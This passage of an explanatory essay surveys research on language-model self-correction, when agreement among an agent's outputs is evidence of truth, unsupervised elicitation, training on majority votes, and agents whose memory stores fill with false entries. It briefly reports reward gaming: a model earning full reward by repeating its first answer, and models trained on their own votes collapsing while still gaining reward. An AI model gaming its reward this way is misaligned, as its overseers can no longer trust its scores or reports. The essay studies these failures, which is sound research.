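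Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers, ran into the second problem as well. A model can earn the full reward on its training problems by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. The new method, SCoRe, therefore works in two stages. The first rewards a good second attempt while holding the first attempt close to what the untrained model would have written, so there are still mistakes to practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

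$$\hat b = \alpha\big(\hat r(y_2,y^*) - \hat r(y_1,y^*)\big)$$

The reward $\hat r$ is 1 if an attempt matches the correct answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds a bonus of $\alpha$, a positive number ideally above 1, and turning a right answer into a wrong one subtracts $\alpha$. Leaving an answer unchanged adds no bonus.

After training, the model solved 60.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 64.4% after review. The model mostly learned to keep right answers. The probability of keeping a right answer (CL) rose from 0.70 to 0.98, while the probability of correcting a wrong one (CS) rose from about 0.10 to 0.15.

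On HumanEval, a programming test, a model trained in the same way scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. Kumar and colleagues trained it on a different set of programming problems, so the skill carried over to at least one new test. The trained models received no hints during the tests, but their training had used thousands of verdicts based on correct answers, so their weights already contained outside information.

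### Where newer models gain from review

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models can gain from review without special training, depending on the task. It compared five models before and after a single review. The clearest gains were on SAT problems, which involve finding true and false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only means going through the list. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On average, review removed about two thirds of the errors, and it spoiled at most 2.1% of any model's answers.

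Gains were smaller on BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Like Kumar and colleagues, Stav and colleagues recorded how many answers changed in each direction, so CL, CS and the limit can be calculated.

| Model and task | Before | After | CL | CS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 24% |
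| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, trained to review | 60.0% | 64.4% | 0.98 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 0.97 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 0.73 | 0.16 | 37% |

The limits assume that later reviews would go like the first, which neither team tested. Still, the table shows how much the result depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed SAT solutions very well, but on BBEH's multiple-choice questions it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only slightly because the model changed 10.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

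Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy each BBEH task was to check, and review tended to produce larger gains on the tasks rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). Review did worse where an answer had no clear standard to meet. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives clues to secret words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. Stav and colleagues did not test whether a model would do better if it used the extra computation to generate several fresh answers and take a vote.

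Stronger models have less to gain from reviewing their answers because they make fewer errors, and perhaps also because those errors are harder to find. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave 500 school mathematics problems to three older models, then asked each to review the solutions it had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and fixed five (17%), while GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%). Li proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak models make calculation slips that a second look can catch. Song and colleagues had similarly found that when models graded each other's answers, a given grader was less useful the stronger the model that had written them.

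Li's evidence for deeper errors is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true repair rate could be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' results. Another weakness is that the models classified their own errors. But the counts do show how many right answers a review can change to wrong ones before accuracy falls. DeepSeek had 470 right answers, so a review of all 500 would have lowered its accuracy if it had made more than five of those wrong, or about 1%. GPT-3.5 had 332 right answers, and a review could have made up to 45 of them wrong, nearly 14%, without lowering its accuracy.

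Li also tested whether a model could tell that its wrong solution was wrong. GPT-3.5 did so for 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku for only 10%, yet they corrected similar shares. Claude must have corrected many solutions by solving the problem again, without recognising that the first attempt was wrong. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100% on this test, and Li didn't measure how often the models rejected right solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% doesn't by itself show that it can tell right solutions from wrong ones.

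Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often check their work along the way. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes several, and points out that asking them to revise tests an additional review on top of the deliberation they have already done. A small gain from the additional review therefore doesn't mean that the earlier checking was useless.

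### The same error under another name

Models often accept a mistake in their own reasoning that they would catch in somebody else's. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the label on the text causes this difference. Software that runs an agent labels each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. Chen and colleagues inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems in which the model carried on without correcting it. Then they asked the model to audit its work. In some runs they first repeated the false step verbatim as a message from the user, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory.

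The label had a large effect on whether the model pointed out the error. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, explicitly rejected the false step in 16.7% of cases when the step appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 70.0% when it also appeared as a memory entry. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate rose from zero to 86.7%. Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task, each with 30 problems, and found significant increases of 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of them. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because repeating the step inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3%.

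These figures measure how often a model flags an error, not how often it gets the right answer. When Chen and colleagues scored the final answers of the same two models, none of the labels made a significant difference. Qwen was right in 76.7% of cases without the relabelled copy and in 80.0% with the memory label. Llama fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, but that drop could be chance in a sample of 30. With the tool label, Llama flagged the error in only 3.3% of cases but got the final answer right in 86.7%. The models had often ignored the false step and recalculated the result without saying so. The experiment is good evidence that labels affect what a model says about an error, but it doesn't show that relabelling makes a model more accurate.

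For an agent that keeps a record, flagging an error may be valuable in itself. If the stock agent silently works out the right order but leaves "lasts six days" in its notes, it will read the false estimate again next week. If it explicitly rejects the estimate, it can write the rejection next to the old entry. But somebody has to find the false step first, and Chen and colleagues knew where it was because they had put it there.

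A reverse experiment tested whether a false claim could mislead a model that had already solved the problem. When the claim was placed in Qwen's own reasoning, the model adopted it as its final answer about 83% of the time. It did so at most 3.3% of the time when the claim carried an outside label, including the memory label. Instructing the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate under the memory label to 70%.

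Reasoning models had less room to improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B flagged 76.7% of the errors in its own reasoning, and no label raised that rate significantly. DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error under every label in a smaller check of 57 trials. But the memory label raised Qwen3-30B's rate by 30 points from 53.3%, so training a model to reason does not always remove the effect.

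## When agreement among an agent's own outputs is evidence of truth

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". He imagines a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to make sure that a story in it is true. The example is part of a discussion of memory, as the notes in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* show. Somebody who doubts a remembered departure time might try to check it by picturing the page of the timetable, but that picture also comes from memory and hasn't been tested either.

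An agent can answer a question several times, ask another model, or look up its earlier conclusions, and then trust the result if everything matches. Sometimes that trust is justified, but the agreement may add no more evidence than a second copy of the same newspaper. Agreement between two newspapers that sent their own reporters is much better evidence, and a short calculation shows how much better.

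### What a match is worth

Take the sensor that reports whether the shelf needs refilling and is right 80% of the time, with yes and no equally likely beforehand. The shop installs a second sensor of the same kind, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

$$\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.04}\approx 0.94$$

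Now suppose that a wiring fault makes the second sensor repeat the first one's output nine times in ten. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 78.4% of cases, and they agree in 96.8%. An answer on which they agree is therefore right only 81% of the time, barely better than one sensor alone. Agreement between the faulty pair is weaker evidence than agreement between the independent pair, even though the independent pair agrees in only 68% of cases.

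Bayes' theorem shows where the difference comes from. Let $A$ be the claim that the shelf needs refilling, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the two sensors' reports that it does. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,A)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A)}$$

Each report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the probability of that report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With two independent sensors, even odds become 1 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. With the wiring fault, the second sensor will almost certainly repeat a yes, with a probability of 0.98 if the claim is true and 0.92 if it is false, so its factor falls from 4 to 1.07.

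The same formula shows that when sources are usually wrong, their agreement is evidence against their shared answer. If two independent sensors are each right only 30% of the time, the answers they agree on are right 16% of the time.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. If two independent counts of a set of boxes are each right 80% of the time, and mistakes are spread evenly over 40 wrong numbers, then a count they agree on is right 99.8% of the time. Real mistakes are not spread evenly, which makes agreement weaker evidence. For example, two agents that miscopy 14 are both quite likely to write 41.

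### Counting votes that share their errors

With many sources, statisticians often summarise the damage from shared errors as an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of votes and $r$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always go wrong together. The formula comes from averaging noisy measurements. Averaging $n$ independent measurements divides the variance by $n$, but correlated errors multiply the result by $1+(n-1)r$. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance.

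For the two sensors with the wiring fault, $r$ is 0.9, so they are worth 1.05 independent votes. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 votes, and a hundred are worth 1.98. Collecting more answers can't raise the total past $1/r$, which is two when the correlation is 0.5. Ten sources with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth 5.3 votes, so finding sources that go wrong for different reasons helps more than asking the same ones again. The formula describes only how much noise the votes cancel. Whether the majority is right also depends on how accurate the voters are.

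### Can beliefs support one another?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether agreement among beliefs is enough to justify them. According to the coherence theory of justification, a belief is justified because it fits into a system of beliefs that support one another. Foundationalists instead hold that justification has to start from some beliefs that don't depend on others, such as direct observations.

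To be coherent, claims must support one another as well as be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun that the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. No claim follows from the other two, but each makes the others more likely. The entries in an agent's record, such as a count, a delivery note and a sales rate, can support one another in the same way.

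The standard objection, which philosophers call the isolation objection, is that a coherent system may have no connection to the world. A related objection is that for any coherent system, there could be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it. For example, two versions of a novel with different endings can be equally coherent, but they can't both be true.

Laurence BonJour, who defended the coherence theory in a 1985 book, replied that the system must include beliefs that come from observation. Some beliefs simply occur to people without any inference, as when somebody looks up and sees a red book. BonJour required any justified system to contain such beliefs and to count them as probably true. But a made-up system can also contain the statement that it receives observations. BonJour conceded in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997) that a consistent coherentist cannot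 rule this out, because the coherentist can only check whether the claim to have observed something fits the rest of the system. The philosopher Susan Haack, whose criticism helped to change BonJour's mind, argues that a pure coherence theory leaves no room for experience to matter. In her own theory, Haack compares knowledge to a crossword, in which the answers have to fit both the clues and one another.

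An agent can fall into BonJour's difficulty quite literally, because it can write "the scanner returned 14" in its record without running any scan.

### What probability theory adds to the argument

BonJour drew on an example from an earlier philosopher, C. I. Lewis. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement is hard to explain unless the story is true, because liars would have many other stories to choose from. Lewis thought the agreement was evidence only if each witness had at least a little credibility to begin with, while BonJour thought independence was enough.

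Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right if independence has its usual meaning in probability theory. In the odds formula, a witness without any credibility has a factor of exactly 1, because that witness is just as likely to tell the story if it is false as if it is true. Independence means that hearing the first witness doesn't change the second one's factor. However many such witnesses agree, the agent keeps multiplying by 1, so the odds don't change.

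Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003, and Olsson in a different way in 2005, that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true. This holds even when the sources are independent and have some credibility, and their reliability is held fixed.

More coherent reports can be less likely to be true. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that two claims are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. If two sources report the same claim $A$, their coherence is therefore $1/P(A)$, which is higher for more surprising claims. Suppose two sources independently give the right answer to yes/no questions 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. If they agree on a claim that was 50% likely beforehand, their coherence is 2 and the claim is now 94% likely to be true. If they agree on a claim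 that was 1% likely beforehand, their coherence is 100, but the claim is now only 14% likely to be true.

Reversing the measure wouldn't help. Suppose instead that the sources name one of a hundred equally likely suspects, and that a mistaken source picks one of the 99 innocent suspects at random. The sources are still right 80% of the time. If they name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty rises from 1% to 99.9%. How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on how the errors arise, and we can't learn that from the content of the reports.

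Some philosophers reject assumptions in these proofs, including the usual definition of independence. Others accept the proofs and look for a weaker connection between coherence and truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that, for almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable. This seems to match everyday experience, in which coherence is a useful rule of thumb and incoherence is usually a good reason to look again.

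An agent can also easily make its record more coherent by adding an explanation. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that such an addition can make a set of claims more coherent but less likely to be true. The claims that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety can't fly fit together much better once someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, but now three claims have to be true instead of two. Bovens and Olsson answered that the larger set can be more likely to be true if another source reported that Tweety is a penguin, because that report is also evidence. If the scanner gives 14 boxes and the supplier gives 41, the stock agent can make the counts fit by writing that the other 27 must be in the back room. But no one has looked there, so the agent has no report to support its explanation.

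### Asking one model many times

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because the software draws each word partly at random. This makes it easy to collect several answers and count them as votes. Since 2022, developers have used majority voting, also known as self-consistency, to choose the most common answer. They have since used votes for other purposes, such as deciding whether to add an entry to a record or having a panel of models grade an entry.

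*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for voting. If each of $N$ answers is independently right with a probability $p$ above one half, then

$$P(\text{majority correct})=\sum_{k=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

and this approaches 1 as $N$ grows. With $p=0.8$, five votes already raise accuracy to 94%. With $p=0.4$, the same five votes lower it to 32%.

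A model's average accuracy doesn't show which of these cases applies. For example, a model might answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly overall, but be right 95% of the time on three quarters of them and 35% of the time on the remaining quarter, where it has a misconception. Voting makes it almost perfect on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the others, so with enough votes its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. Two matching answers are right 87% of the time, rather than the 94% expected if each answer independently had an 80% chance of being right. The answers to each question are sampled independently, but the misconception affects all of them. Across all the questions, the errors have a correlation of 0.42, so even a thousand answers count as at most 2.4 independent votes.

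Researchers at the University of Oxford introduced a related measure in 2023, called semantic entropy. It groups a model's answers by meaning, so that "14 boxes" and "there are fourteen" count as the same answer, and then calculates

$$SE=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If ten answers all mean 14, the entropy is zero. If five mean 14 and five mean 41, it is one bit. High entropy is a useful warning that the model is guessing. Low entropy shows only that the model keeps giving the same answer, as it also will if it answers ten times from the supplier's wrong message.

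Both methods therefore suit errors that vary from one attempt to the next. The stock agent's six-day estimate may be such an error. If the agent redoes the division ten times, it will probably get fewer than five days in most attempts, and the six-day estimate will stand out.

### Other models, and debates between them

Asking a different model should help because it may have been trained on different data and in different ways, but models tend to find the same things hard. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) studied tip-of-the-tongue failures, where a model can't come up with a word, and tried to predict when a model would fail. It measured each prediction method by its AUC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

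The average failure rate of five other models on an item predicted whether the model itself would fail with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a classifier that read the model's own internal activity. Simple properties, such as how common and how long a word is, explain some of this. They predicted failure with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.61 in English and 0.73 to 0.75 in Chinese.

The study shows that the models' failures on the same items are far from independent, but it doesn't separate those failures by whether the models gave the same wrong answer, so it can't show how often they would agree on something false. Giving the same wrong answer is the more serious problem, because comparing answers reveals an error if six models fail in six different ways but doesn't if they all repeat one popular misconception.

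In a debate, several models, or several copies of one, read each other's answers and revise their own. This usually produces more agreement. How strongly that agreement suggests the answer is right depends on whether it arose before or after the agents read each other's answers. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, with independent errors. If all three agree before reading each other's answers, their answer is right 98.5% of the time. If they split two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time, as often as a single agent.

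Suppose the three agents now debate, and the outvoted agent gives in each time. Every debate ends unanimously, and the final answer is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a plain majority vote. When the agents began with a split, it is right 80% of the time. Someone who reads only the final round can't tell whether the agents agreed from the start, which would justify 98.5% confidence, or began with a split, which would justify 80%. A record should therefore keep the answers that agents gave before they saw one another's.

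Debate can beat voting when an agent produces an argument that the others can check. For example, an agent in the minority should win if it points out that 14 divided by 3 is less than 5. But a confident majority can also persuade a correct agent to change its answer. Huang and colleagues found that models change many right answers to wrong ones when they review them. They also compared debate with voting on school mathematics, and voting did better when both methods used the same number of answers.

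### Using consistency to find out what a model knows

So far, the agent has compared answers to one question. A more ambitious approach uses consistency across many questions to find the truth without any correct answers to learn from. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS. They turned each claim into a pair of texts, one that answers yes to the question whether the claim is true and one that answers no. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activity, to minimise

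$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

for each pair, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the yes version and the no version. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything. According to Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, CCS did better on ten varied datasets than simply asking the model.

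Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many features besides truth behave this way. Suppose each text mentions whether a character, Alice, thinks the claim is true. A probe that assigns 1 to the version Alice would choose and 0 to the other has zero loss, whether or not Alice is right. In their experiments, CCS often found such features instead of the truth.

This is a measurable version of the philosophers' objection about rival coherent systems. Even when a consistent probe separates true statements from false ones, swapping its "true" and "false" labels throughout doesn't change its loss, so researchers who test CCS have to use correct answers to decide which label is which.

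Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a stronger kind of coherence. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of claims as true or false, and it looks for the labels that maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from its claim $x_i$ and all the other labelled claims in the dataset $D$. $\mathcal I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the resulting labels.

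The first part of the formula deals with the swapping problem. One set of claims in the paper includes "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its reverse. Swapping all the labels would create no contradiction, but a model trained on a great deal of text rates the swapped labels as much less plausible, based on what its weights encode from that text.

The table shows that the results were close to those of training on correct labels. The GSM8K task is to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, the TruthfulQA task is to judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Alpaca has no strictly correct labels, so the last column gives the result for training on one person's judgment of each pair.

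| Test | CCS | ICM | Correct or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM trains the whole model while CCS only reads its activations, so coherence isn't the only difference between them. A comparison with majority voting is more informative. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model, label every claim ten times, and used the majority label for training. This gave 81.9% on TruthfulQA, nine points below ICM. Making labels for different claims fit together worked better than asking repeatedly about one claim at a time.

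Even when ICM's initial labels were all wrong, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because later steps corrected many of them. Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using ICM's labels as the source of feedback. On average, it matched a version trained with professional human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

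This is the best evidence that consistency can lead a model towards the truth. Consistency helps here because training has already given the model a clear concept of a correct mathematical solution or a common false belief. To test a case without such a concept, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and had the model label the better poem in each pair. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's training connected good poems with the sun. For the same reason, an agent can't find out how many boxes are on a shelf by making its outputs consistent.

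Canavan and colleagues then tested how well consistency methods work when another feature stands out more than truth. They gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one of them at random. In some runs, a character in the prompt agreed with the chosen solution. In others, that solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. The methods lost the most accuracy when the distraction was a character's agreement, which stood out most to the models. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the models were asked whether the statements were factually correct.

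The experiments didn't include ICM itself, but they did include a related method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. Combining several consistency methods helped somewhat, as did adding a few easy examples with correct answers, but neither was reliable. For an agent's record, this suggests that if most of the notes reflect the owner's opinions, the most coherent reading may be whatever the owner believes.

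### Training on majority votes

Some researchers have gone further and used agreement to change the model's weights. The model answers each question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards every answer that matches the majority, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. Zuo and colleagues called their version test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of competition problems. Both scores are for the majority answer among 64 attempts at each problem.

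It isn't obvious where such a gain could come from, because the majority vote on any single question only returns what the model already tends to answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the model's likeliest answer drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether it is right or wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that the method will help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. This difference in accuracy is another case of the generation-verification gap.

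*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step adds up the weight changes computed from a large batch of questions and applies the total to the shared weights. A question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in its answer. A wrong majority therefore does little harm to its own question, as long as the wrong majorities in the batch don't all push the weights in the same direction.

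They put this into a formula. If $v_1,\dots,v_B$ are the changes that $B$ questions call for, $s^2$ is their average squared size and $\bar\rho$ measures how far they point the same way, then

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2=Bs^2\big(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

The last factor reduces the effective number of votes. Unrelated errors have a $\bar\rho$ of about zero, so their total grows only with the square root of $B$. The correct signal shares a direction, so it grows in proportion to $B$ and exceeds the total error in a large enough batch.

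To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted about 20% of a set of correct labels. When they chose which labels to corrupt at random, the training step still pointed in the right direction, with an alignment of 1.01 (1 is perfect, and the excess is sampling error). When they chose the same share using a rule based on answer length, alignment fell to 0.29. When they used that rule to corrupt about 30%, alignment was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way. In all five models they examined, real majority votes behaved like the labels with random errors.

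They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems outside its training set. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these before training. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed. Training added no new facts about the problems, but the model became better at using what it already knew, which is the kind of gain computation can provide.

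Training on correct answers still worked better than training on majority votes. On the full set of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to 77.2%. The difference was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 26.2 points with training on correct answers and 23.7 points with training on votes. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first attempt.

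These runs were short, and longer ones often fail. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recounts, Shafayat and colleagues found that a model can improve at first and then collapse as it learns to exploit its own votes. A model that gives the same answer every time earns the full reward, even if the answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained several small models on majority votes for longer. Only one, which its developers had specialised in mathematics, stayed stable. Another kept earning more reward while it got worse at mathematics.

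Wilson and colleagues saw a possible early sign of this. Errors were slightly related from one step to the next and built up slightly faster than chance would explain. The researchers expect voting to do worst where many questions share a misconception or where the model answers the same questions repeatedly.

A collapse can be hard to notice. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that had collapsed on mathematics scored about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, and their reasoning still looked orderly. Newer methods try to intervene earlier. TTRL-Guard, for example, is designed to detect correct answers that are losing votes before a wrong answer wins the majority. But all of these methods still base the reward on the model's own answers.

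### Telling good agreement from bad

Agreement is evidence of truth only if each source is more likely to make a claim when the claim is true than when it is false, the sources don't go wrong for the same reason, and they didn't adjust their answers to match. When a method searches for the most coherent set of labels, truth must also be more salient in the model than any other pattern that fits equally well.

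An agent can partly check whether its outputs are independent if its record shows which entries go back to the same message. The record won't show which errors come from shared training, because two models that learned the same misconception will each give their own reasons for it.

The rate of agreement also doesn't show whether agreement is good evidence of truth. The two sensors with the wiring fault agree 96.8% of the time, and so would two independent sensors that are each right 98.4% of the time. When the independent sensors agree, their answer is almost certainly right, while an answer the faulty pair agrees on is right 81% of the time. Both pairs' logs would still contain the same number of matches. The owner can tell the pairs apart by going to the shelf and checking. In a hundred visits, the independent sensors would almost never both be wrong, while the faulty ones would both be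 wrong about 18 times.

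## What happens when an agent reads back its own conclusions

When the stock agent answers a question from its notes and saves the answer as a new note, the record gains an entry but no new information about the shelf. The next time someone asks, the agent may retrieve both the new entry and the one it came from, and write a third. After a few weeks, most of the record may repeat a false figure, or true answers may outnumber the false one so heavily that the agent rarely retrieves it.

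### One question, asked 150 times

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues studied this loop in its simplest form. They invented companies such as Baldrix Holdings, gave each a figure such as 68.91M, and made a false version of each figure by changing one digit. In the main experiment, the store started with ten entries, nine of them false. At each step, the software drew eight entries at random, the model used them to answer a plain question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store. After 150 steps, the store held 160 entries.

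The software never deletes anything, and no new information about the company arrives. The prompt doesn't warn the model that entries may be wrong. There is no attacker, so the model wrote every false entry except the nine planted ones. Because the companies are invented, the models can't have learned the answer in training, and without any entries they never gave the right figure.

The important property of a model in this loop is its copy probability, $c(j)$, the chance that it gives a false answer when $j$ of the eight entries are false. Chen and colleagues measured it directly from the logs of 220 runs, in which five open models each worked on 44 companies. They call a run captured if it ends with more than half of the store false. To test whether copy probability alone explains how often runs are captured, they replaced each model with a rule that answers falsely with probability $c(j)$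 and simulated the loop thousands of times.

| Model | Copies with 4 of 8 false | With 6 of 8 | With 7 of 8 | With 8 of 8 | Captured, simulated | Captured, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 61.4% | 68.2% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 80.7% | 72.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 83.5% | 81.8% |
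| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simulated rates are within about nine points of the observed ones. Chen and colleagues measured the copy probability for this comparison on the same runs they were predicting. When they instead measured it on half of the companies and predicted the other half, the average error was still only seven or eight points. Measuring it on just three companies gave poor predictions, such as that 8.5% of Gemma's runs would end captured.

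### Drift and the ceiling

Let $f$ be the false share of a store with $n$ entries. A false answer raises the number of false entries by one, and any answer raises the total by one. If $X$ is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one, the share changes by

$$\frac{nf+X}{n+1}-f=\frac{X-f}{n+1}$$

At the start, nine of the ten entries are false. Adding a false answer raises the share of false entries from 90% to 90.9%, while adding a true one lowers it to 81.8%. By the end, one answer can change the share by at most 0.6 percentage points.

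The average change depends on $g(f)$, the chance of a false answer when a share $f$ of the store is false. This is the copy probability averaged over the different sets of eight entries that the software might draw. Written as a continuous process, the drift is

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{g(f)-f}{n}$$

The share of false answers in the store tends to rise when the answers the model adds are false more often than those already there, and to fall when they are false less often.

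The one true and nine false entries that the store starts with can't be removed, which limits the final share of false entries. That share can be at most 159/160 (99.4%), if all 150 answers are false, and at least 9/160 (5.6%), if all of them are true.

An append-only store never loses the true figure, but the agent may rarely see it. When one entry out of 160 is true, a random draw of eight includes it only 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested a milder case, in which 90% of the entries were false and models answered each question eight times, each time from a separate draw. Gemma was right on 18.8% of single attempts, but it was right at least once in eight attempts on 62.5% of the questions. They conclude that contamination makes an agent lose determinism but not information. This is true of the store, but it doesn't help the agent much, because an agent with eight conflicting answers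 still can't tell which one is right.

### Why most runs end near one extreme

Of the 220 runs, 39 ended with at most 30.6% of the store false and 173 with at least 51.2% false. Only eight ended in between, where an even spread would have put about a fifth of the runs. The lower group averaged 16% false and the upper group 95%. Almost no runs ended near the overall average of 79%.

The copy probabilities explain this split. Gemma nearly always gives the true answer when six of the eight entries are false, and nearly always gives the false one when seven are. Each true answer makes the next draw more likely to contain true entries and so produce another true answer. False answers reinforce themselves in the same way, so a half-true store is unstable. Chen and colleagues confirmed that this feedback is responsible by simulating a model that ignores the entries and answers falsely 30% of the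 time. Without the feedback, more than a third of runs ended between 35% and 50% false.

They also followed two of Gemma's runs step by step, choosing the ones with the lowest and highest final shares.

| Step | First run: false entries drawn | Answer | Store false afterwards | Second run: false entries drawn | Answer | Store false afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | true | 81.8% | 7 of 8 | false | 90.9% |
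| 2 | 6 of 8 | true | 75.0% | 7 of 8 | false | 91.7% |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | false | 76.9% | 8 of 8 | false | 92.3% |
| 4 | 6 of 8 | true | 71.4% | 7 of 8 | false | 92.9% |
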